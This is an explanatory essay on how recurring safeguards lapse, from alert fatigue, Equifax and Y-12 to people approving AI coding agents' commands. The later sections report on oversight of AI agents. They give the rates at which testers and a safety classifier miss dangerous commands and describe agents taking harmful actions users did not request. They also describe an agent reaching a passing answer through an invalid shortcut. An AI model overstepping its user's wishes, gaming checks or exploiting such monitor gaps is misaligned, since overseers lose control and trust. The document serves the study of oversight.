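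Staff in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, speak of alert fatigue when the number of alerts wears them down and they stop examining each one properly. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts for their 2022 paper *99% False Positives*. The analysts attributed many alarms to what the paper calls benign triggers, where the detector correctly recognised suspicious behaviour but there was a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator doing maintenance. A more accurate detector would not get rid of such alarms unless it also had information about what the organisation's staff were doing.

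A 2025 review of alert fatigue by Shahroz Tariq and colleagues considers how automation could take over some of this work. Software that removes false alarms makes genuine cases more common among those people still have to examine, whereas an email filter makes them rarer. If the software removed 90 per cent of the false alarms in the example and kept every genuine one, 9 per cent of the remaining alarms would be genuine. It would be much less useful if it also discarded genuine alarms, since nobody would look at them again.

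Interviews are good evidence that analysts feel overwhelmed, but they can't show how many real attacks analysts dismiss, because attacks that everyone missed go unrecorded. Some individual cases are known. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, for example, guards had grown used to false alarms before intruders got in.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

People can also stop paying attention to a warning simply because they have seen it before. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply as early as the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

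In 2018 the same team reported two longer experiments. One used a brain scanner and an eye tracker to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, although it recovered at least partly from one day to the next. In the other, a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Adherence fell substantially when the warnings had a fixed design, but when the design changed it fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

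Varying a warning's design takes little work, and a laboratory could do it for the message that asks an operator to confirm that the machine is offline. The variation makes people look, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true. If 99 warnings in 100 are false, people may learn to dismiss them in every colour and layout. The same risk applies to anyone who approves an AI agent's commands one at a time.

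Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found much less neglect when they examined more than 25 million real browser warnings in 2013. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings that a site's security certificate was faulty, but 70 per cent of Chrome's.

So people do not routinely ignore security warnings. The difference between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design affects whether people heed it. In 2015 Felt and other colleagues reported that a redesigned certificate warning in Chrome led nearly 30 per cent more users to turn back, even though the team had failed in its aim of making people understand the warning. Accuracy probably matters too. Herley argued that practically all the certificate warnings users see are false alarms, in which case clicking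 through them is often reasonable. Malware warnings, by contrast, are rarely false.

These results are consistent with the habituation experiments, because most people in the browser data probably saw a malware warning only occasionally, while the experiments' participants saw warnings repeatedly. An operator who confirms the same message before each of 500 runs a year is more like the experiments' participants.

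### Planting threats for people to find

If people miss threats because they rarely see them, an organisation can plant harmless fake ones so that they see them more often. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

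So far, airports have used the system mainly for training and for measuring performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback. In the other condition, the students saw an additional 50 displays with feedback. For some students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered among the rest, which raised the overall share with a T from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. For others, half of the 50 contained a T, and all 50 came in a single block. Both arrangements improved the detection of real targets without increasing false alarms.

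In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised the detection rate for real ones from 68 to 76 per cent. A final experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, rather than by giving people feedback.

Planted targets have to resemble the real ones, however. In another of the experiments, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. When as few as a fifth of the planted targets were Os, they found slightly more of the real Os too. Similarly, if the problems planted in a laboratory are all unplugged cables, its operators will not get better at noticing an unexpected link through the file server.

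The evidence from other studies is mixed. Wolfe and other colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Extra false alarms would be a serious problem in cancer screening but a small one on the test machine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image. A laboratory with enough staff could therefore have a second operator check the connection, provided neither relies on the other.

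False feedback can also make people less strict. In one study, researchers told searchers that they had missed targets when there had been none, and the searchers then detected more of the real ones. But operators who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust later feedback. Planting targets has a similar effect and is honest as long as the laboratory tells operators that it does this.

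In the earlier example, 10 of an operator's 500 runs a year have an open connection, so she sees a problem in 2 per cent of her checks. If the laboratory adds 50 rehearsals in which it has changed the status line, the share rises to 11 per cent. No agent should be on the machine during a rehearsal, because an operator who missed the change would otherwise start the agent with the connection open. The rehearsals should also imitate every kind of opening the laboratory can think of.

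Rehearsals would be useful even if they did not sharpen anyone's attention, because they measure how often she misses an open connection. The laboratory cannot estimate that from her 199 entries of "offline". If she misses 4 out of 20 planted connections, it can estimate her miss rate at 20 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent, but even 6 per cent is too high if the laboratory treats her signature as proof that the machine is offline.

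## How security controls lapse in organisations

Rehearsals can show how often an operator misses a particular kind of problem. But a recurring safeguard also depends on other people in the organisation, such as those who keep the list of machines, pay for repairs or renew certificates. The best figures on how reliably such work gets done come from patching, because scanning software can record when a known flaw appears on a machine and when it disappears.

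### More flaws than anyone has time to patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used, which organisations have a clearer reason to fix than any others. For its latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report, the telecoms company Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws that are still open, so patching is probably slower than it suggests.

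The share of flaws fixed could fall without people doing less patching, because there were more flaws to fix. SecurityWeek reports that the median organisation had 50 per cent more flaws from the list to deal with than the year before. If an organisation had 100 of these flaws in 2024 and fixed 38 per cent, it fixed 38 and left 62 open. If it had 150 a year later and fixed 26 per cent, it fixed 39 and left 111 open. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it fits *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), in which the company that supplied the patching data describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind.

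His employer, Qualys, sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it gains when customers worry about patching. The measure may also be too strict. If "fully" means on every affected machine, a company that has patched 990 of 1,000 computers counts as not having finished. But an organisation that doesn't scan its machines leaves no such records, and it probably patches less than one that does.

Attackers exploit delays in patching software. Software flaws accounted for 31 per cent of the incidents that Verizon analysed and stolen passwords for 13 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Stolen passwords had previously been the most common way in.

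Deadlines seem to help somewhat. A 2021 directive gave US federal agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly discovered flaws after CISA listed them. CISA said in 2023 that listed flaws were fixed nine days sooner on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. Agencies might have fixed these flaws sooner even without a deadline, because they knew attackers were using them.

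### Why known flaws stay open

Present bias can delay a patch, and so can a reasonable judgement that it isn't worth the effort. Organisations also have duller reasons.

One reason security controls lapse is that organisations don't know what software they use. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into a vast number of other products. Many organisations had no list of where they used it, so they had to search for it before they could patch it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or more than 16 years of work for one person.

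People also delay patches because they fear breaking something. A patch can crash the system it is supposed to protect, so careful organisations test it first and then wait for a quiet night to install it. The person responsible is also more likely to be blamed for installing a bad patch than for waiting. If the patch takes down the payment system, everyone will know by morning who installed it, whereas waiting will probably not lead to a breach, and few people would trace a breach to the delay.

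Responsibility is often unclear too. A security team may hear about the flaw, while another team runs the software and a manager decides when it can go offline. If a patch requires five steps by different people, and each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), even though each person rarely fails.

The containment software on the laboratory's test machine could easily go without updates because nobody takes responsibility for it. The engineers who run agents may assume that the computing department updates it, while the computing department may leave the machine alone because it isn't on the office network.

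### Equifax and the certificate nobody renewed

In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a company that compiles credit records. Two official investigations examined the breach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, based *Data Protection* (2018) mostly on what Equifax and its consultant reported, and did not independently verify the company's security. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises an inquiry by the committee's Republican staff, who reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees.

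On 8 March 2017 a government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. Two days later, unknown people found the flaw on the Equifax website where consumers dispute errors in their credit records, and they got in but took nothing. Equifax had circulated the warning among its system administrators, but the recipient list was out of date, and the people who would have installed the patch never received it. The company also scanned its network a week after the warning, but the scan missed the flaw on the dispute website.

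Attackers began to extract data on 13 May. The website needed access to only three databases, but nothing separated these from the rest, and the attackers found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to 48 more. Over about 76 days, they ran some 9,000 queries, far more than normal operations would need.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of this kind of activity. The device needed a valid certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date, to read encrypted traffic. After the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks discovered the problem and installed a new certificate. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked the addresses involved, then noticed suspicious traffic from another address, owned by a German internet provider.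 According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), these warning signs led the company to shut the website down.

The two investigations give different figures for how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says Equifax failed to renew it for 19 months. Part of the difference may be that GAO counted to the start of the theft in May 2017 and the committee to the renewal in July 2017. Even so, GAO's figure implies that the certificate expired in July 2016, and the committee's implies around the end of 2015. The 19-month figure is probably better, because the committee had access to far more documents and GAO was repeating what Equifax officials had told it. On either account, encrypted traffic went uninspected throughout the theft.

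The table gives the most likely cause of each failure. These are judgements based on the published facts, since neither investigation sorts the failures this way.

| What should have happened | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches whoever installs patches | The recipient list was out of date | Lack of ownership: nobody kept the list current |
| The scan finds the vulnerable website | The scan missed it | A technical failure, then misjudgement if staff took the result as proof |
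| Someone renews the certificate | It stayed expired for many months | Lack of ownership |
| Someone notices that inspection has stopped | Nobody acted on it until July 2017 | Inattention, or no one had the job of looking |
| Databases are separate and passwords encrypted | One break-in opened 51 databases | Misjudgement of the consequences, or a choice to save effort |

Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains, so the problem was evidently the lack of a reliable renewal process rather than one person's slip. The House Oversight Committee also found no clear lines of authority in how the company managed its computer systems, and a gap between the people who wrote policy and the people who ran the systems.

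Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that the person responsible for passing on the instruction to patch had failed to do so. The day before he testified, the company dismissed an executive for not forwarding the warning, although nobody had told him to forward it. Replacing one person would not have updated the recipient list or renewed the other certificates.

The committee called the Equifax breach entirely preventable. That is easier to say in hindsight, because other organisations leave known flaws open for just as long without making the news. The theft began 66 days after the warning. In Verizon's data for 2025, the median fix took 43 days, and most listed flaws were not fully fixed. Equifax's delay in patching was therefore fairly ordinary, but the missing inspection and the shared access to databases made the breach much more damaging than it had to be.

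### Broken cameras at a nuclear weapons plant

Equifax had thousands of staff and an enormous number of machines. A small, carefully selected team might do better, as Babcock and colleagues hoped of the people who would guard an AGI. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee is a useful test of this hope because trained, armed guards protected a single building there, and the stakes were very high.

Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into the Y-12 nuclear site and reached the building that holds most of the American stockpile of highly enriched uranium. *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog group POGO, recounts that they sang and chanted there until a single guard came to investigate 20 minutes later. Guards had ignored the alarms that sounded during the break-in. False alarms were routine, and the cameras covering the area were broken.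 Officers inside the building heard the activists hammering on the outer wall and assumed it was maintenance work.

The *Special Report* (2012) by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found failures at several levels, including poor responses to alarms, failure to maintain critical security equipment and too much reliance on compensatory measures. Compensatory measures are temporary substitutes for a safeguard that isn't working, such as sending a patrol past a broken camera. They are sensible for a day or two, but they also make the repair less urgent, and people can come to accept them as normal, much as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged rings.

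The false alarms and the broken cameras made each other worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has 100 false alarms a night. Checking each one on camera takes 30 seconds, or 50 minutes in total. If the cameras are broken, a guard has to spend 15 minutes walking to each location, and the same alarms take 25 hours of work. A guard force that does not have 25 hours available has to ignore some alarms, and the guards may be unable to tell which ones are safe to ignore.

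Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility*, which relays a New York Times account of the inspector general's findings, reports that some sites fixed broken cameras and sensors within 24 hours, while Y-12 allowed 5 to 10 days, as a goal rather than a rule. Suppose a site has 30 cameras and each breaks once a year, independently of the others. If repairs take one day, the chance that at least one camera is broken at any given moment is about 8 per cent. If they take ten days, it is about 57 per cent, even though the cameras break just as often.

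People had noticed the broken equipment, so more observant or cautious guards would not have got the cameras repaired. But according to Security Magazine, federal officials thought the rules kept them from complaining to the security contractor. One contractor ran the plant and another supplied the guards, which made it even less clear who had to fix a broken camera. So at Y-12, as at Equifax, the safeguard failed partly because responsibility for it was unclear.

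The DOE Office of Inspector General reports that during an inspection after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security test in the patrol vehicle of the guard-force official escorting him. Guards were due to take the test the next day, and federal officials had to rewrite it. Whatever the reason the copy was there, a test that people have seen beforehand is a poor measure of how they would perform without warning. A laboratory that plants open connections for its operators to find will likewise underestimate their miss rate if they know which day the rehearsal will be.

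Y-12 is a single case, chosen because it went badly, so it can't show how often guards at such places fail. It does show that training and high stakes are not enough to keep guards responding to alarms. After years of false alarms, the guards at Y-12 had come to assume that alarms were false.

### Does security training last?

Organisations often respond to lapses with more training. Phishing training provides the best evidence of how long the effects of training last, because employers can send staff simulated phishing emails and count how many people click.

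Reinheimer and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a training programme in a German public agency with 409 employees. Employees were significantly better at telling phishing from legitimate emails right after the training and remained so four months later, but after six months the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The researchers then tried four kinds of reminder. Videos and interactive examples worked best, and their effect lasted at least another six months. Training is therefore a safeguard that somebody has to remember to repeat.

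These employees knew that they were judging emails. Studies of people at work, who are usually thinking about something else, are less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Some employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email then saw a page explaining what they had missed. The page left them more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because it made them feel that the company was looking after their security.

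The largest of the three studies, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, covered more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months the researchers sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. Staff also had to take a security course every year. The researchers found no significant relationship between how recently staff had taken the course and how often they clicked, although there should have been one if the course worked and its effect faded. Training that appeared after a click reduced later failures by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

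Training that only slightly reduces each employee's chance of clicking on a phishing email hardly protects an organisation when one click is enough to let an attacker in. Suppose 20 employees receive the same email and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 88 per cent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the chance of at least one click falls only to 82 per cent.

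The content of the email mattered much more. In Ho and colleagues' study, fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but almost 31 per cent clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, more than half of the employees had failed at least once. So one can't divide staff neatly into careful and careless people, and a hospital that dismissed everyone who clicked would soon lose most of its staff.

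Few people read the training, which was part of the problem. About three quarters spent a minute or less on the page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The German results and the hospital results are compatible if training improves people's ability to recognise phishing but does little to make them look for it on a busy day. The operator who has typed "offline" 199 times has the same weakness. A course could teach her to read every network setting, but that wouldn't guarantee that she looks properly at the status line months later.

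Employees in Lain and colleagues' study did keep using one safeguard, a button for reporting suspicious emails, throughout the 15 months. Enough of them reported quickly for the company to detect new attacks early. The button probably remained effective because it needs only a few alert people out of thousands, and nobody has to be alert every time. A test machine with only one operator doesn't have this advantage.

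### Taking the recurring task away from people

If people can't be relied on to repeat a task for years, an organisation can automate it, as many do with software updates. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) studied how 8.4 million computers received fixes for 1,593 security flaws in ten common applications. Applications that updated themselves got fixes significantly faster than the others. Computers belonging to security analysts also got them faster, so knowledge and motivation help too, but an organisation can switch on automatic updates far more easily than it can give all its staff an analyst's knowledge and motivation.

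Automation would not have solved every problem described above. Equifax had built its dispute website itself, with Apache Struts as one component. A web browser can usually update itself overnight because its maker has tested the new version as a whole, but when a component of a custom system changes, the organisation's own programmers normally have to rebuild and test the system. They must first know that the system contains that component.

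Automatic updates also create a new danger. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many safeguards fail together for the same reason. Administrators who had to remember to install the update themselves would have done so on different days, and most would have heard about the fault first. A supplier can get much the same protection by updating a small share of machines and waiting to see whether problems appear before updating the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to only 1 per cent of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed at that stage.

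Web certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers, are an unusual case because the industry has decided to make renewing them by hand impractical. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages. The table shows how many renewals an organisation with 300 certificates would need each year if it renewed each one just before it expired.

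| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year for 300 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | about 275 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | about 550 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | about 1,100 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 2,330 |

An administrator who forgets 1 renewal in 100 would let about 3 certificates expire a year under the old limit and about 23 under the final one. Few organisations will tolerate that, so most will have to automate renewal. Since 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued free 90-day certificates, which programs on the website's server can renew automatically.

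Shorter lifetimes have other benefits, such as limiting how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, but they also give people more frequent practice at renewal. If a certificate is renewed once a year, the person who knew how to do it may leave before the next renewal. With renewals every few weeks, people will notice a broken process while those who set it up are probably still there.

The schedule applies only to certificates that browsers trust by default. Many internal systems use certificates that an organisation issues to itself, with whatever lifetime it chooses, so a device inside a company's network could still depend on somebody remembering to renew its certificate. An expired certificate on such a device can also be harder to notice than one on a website, where visitors see a warning within minutes and complain. Traffic kept flowing after the certificate on Equifax's inspection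 device expired, so customers had nothing to complain about. If the device had blocked the traffic it couldn't inspect, someone would probably have renewed the certificate the same day. Blocking the traffic would have caused an outage, though, and avoiding outages is a common reason for setting up such devices to let traffic through.

The program that renews certificates can also stop working, so an organisation needs a separate alarm that alerts someone when a certificate is close to expiry. Automated renewal leaves people less to do, but the failures they still have to catch are rare, and people are bad at noticing rare failures. Let's Encrypt used to email reminders before certificates expired but ended the service in 2025, so an administrator who relied on them as a backup now needs another one.

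The test machine has to be offline during runs, but automatic updates need a connection. The laboratory could have the machine fetch updates from an internal server between runs, and have a program block that connection before an agent starts. Nobody would then need to remember to install updates, but someone would have to keep the internal server patched and make sure it does not give the agent a path to the internet.

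## People approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents show a person an approval prompt and wait for an answer before doing something that could cause damage. Like the check of the network connection, this safeguard recurs, and it gives the person control over every risky step only if they read the two-hundredth prompt as carefully as the first.

### When trusting a machine is a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or action with too little checking. How much checking is enough depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. In an invented example, an operator needs 20 seconds to read an approval prompt properly, 1 in 5,000 of the agent's commands is harmful, and careful reading catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If a harmful command takes 10 hours to put right, reading a prompt saves an average of 0.8 × 36,000/5,000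 ≈ 6 seconds, which is less than the reading takes, so the operator is right to approve without reading. If a harmful command from an equally reliable agent takes 1,000 hours to put right, reading saves almost 10 minutes per prompt, and approving without reading is a bad mistake.

A low rate of checking is not enough to show automation bias. Approving a harmful action despite a visible sign of harm is better evidence, as is checking no more carefully when a mistake would be disastrous than when it would be trivial. Trust can also be justified for one kind of action and not for another, since an agent that has sorted text files correctly for months may never have handled backups.

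In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice, yet has to step in when the job is unusually hard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents.

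In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simple flight simulation in which a program watched the engine gauges for faults and sometimes missed one. The program's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People caught far more of the program's misses when its reliability varied. They also did well when watching the gauges was their only task. Someone supervising a coding agent often has other work to do and a steadily reliable agent, the combination under which people in the simulation missed the most faults.

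### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous ones, makes most of the approval decisions for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the change.

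In the main experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The command could not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

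| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Apparently the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

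Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation or the rarity of dangerous commands could explain the decline. But people who reach their fiftieth prompt may also differ from those who don't, for example because they approve things faster or have a harder task. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether it chose the moment at random.

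Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if people working on their own code refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve almost half of those commands.

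The classifier's 89 per cent is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, since a program that blocked every command would score 100. The experiment gives no such rate, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. That version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, is asking for a set of code changes to be tidied, not giving permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

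The 17 per cent figure is rough because it represents only 9 of 52 cases, but it comes from real work, and Anthropic called it "the honest number". Anthropic also warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. The 2026 experiment is consistent with that warning, because it compared the classifier with people who mostly clicked through the prompts and provides little evidence about people who read every command.

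For containment, even 89 per cent may be too low. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands in a year and the classifier has an independent 11 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 69 per cent. The misses may also not be independent. A flaw in one classifier affects everyone who relies on it and so could be a common-cause failure, whereas different people overlook at least partly different things.

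### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are routine, so careful users who read every prompt might approve just as many. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands.

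The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. But the plan rejections show that people are willing to refuse an agent when they have an opinion about the question. A plan also appears once, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas the prompts interrupt her repeatedly after she has started thinking about something else.

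Many users switch off some approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used a mode that bypasses the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were so broad that the agent could do practically anything.

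Switching off the approval prompts can be reasonable, for example if the agent works on an isolated copy of files that the user can easily restore. The settings also at least show that the prompts are off. If someone leaves the prompts on but approves each action without checking it, the record will show that a human approved everything, and a supervisor who reads it will think the work was safer than it was.

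Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

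### Neglect or a change of method

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months earlier, gives a more favourable account of how people supervise agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

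Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving each step, they watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the change would be sensible if trust in the agent was justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

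But a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that people would stop a dangerous action. People interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The increase is also small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

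A person can refuse an approval prompt before the agent acts, but if she is only watching the agent work, she can only interrupt an action that has already begun. If she sees the agent editing the wrong file, she can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent sends confidential data to an outside website, it may finish before she has read the line on the screen. So watching and interrupting can replace approval for mistakes she can undo, but it is a poor substitute for approval when she can't undo them.

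Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Instead of approving each step, the developers set limits before the agent started, worked on the plan with it, watched some of the work and reviewed the result. They aimed to supervise efficiently rather than perfectly, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the developers' habits may not be typical.

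According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers in these interviews also assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. That assumption matters if people read plans but skim commands. Carefully reviewing a plan gives good protection only while the agent follows the plan, and a developer who approves every command without reading it cannot tell when the agent departs from the plan.

Rehearsals with planted dangers, like those for the connection check, could show whether experienced operators have changed how they supervise agents or have stopped paying attention, which a count of approvals or interruptions cannot show.

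### Reviewing finished work

People who skip the prompts may still catch mistakes when they review the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study independent of any AI company's product launch. Thirty-six people each did six small programming tasks with a coding agent the researchers had prepared. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which violated one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

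Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, 10 reported checking more thoroughly on the task where they caught it. It may therefore be more informative to have operators log what they checked than whether they are sure.

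People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so keyboard activity is a poor measure of how well someone is supervising.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is statistically significant, even after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. The result fits Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's simulation, in which people watched the program more closely if it sometimes performed badly for a while.

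Programming skill seemed to help, although both groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions actually performed. Both practice and this feedback may have contributed to the improvement, but supervisors of real agents rarely learn what they have missed.

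Even experts who are looking for mistakes can find this kind of review hard. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

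In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked the labels by plotting the movement of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, he knew something was wrong. This check takes a few seconds, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages start counting at zero and others at one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when it moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot would still look right because the lines would still alternate.

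Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she knows what the agent can do, sees what it is doing and has enough control over it. Developers often give her a pause button but little help deciding when to press it.

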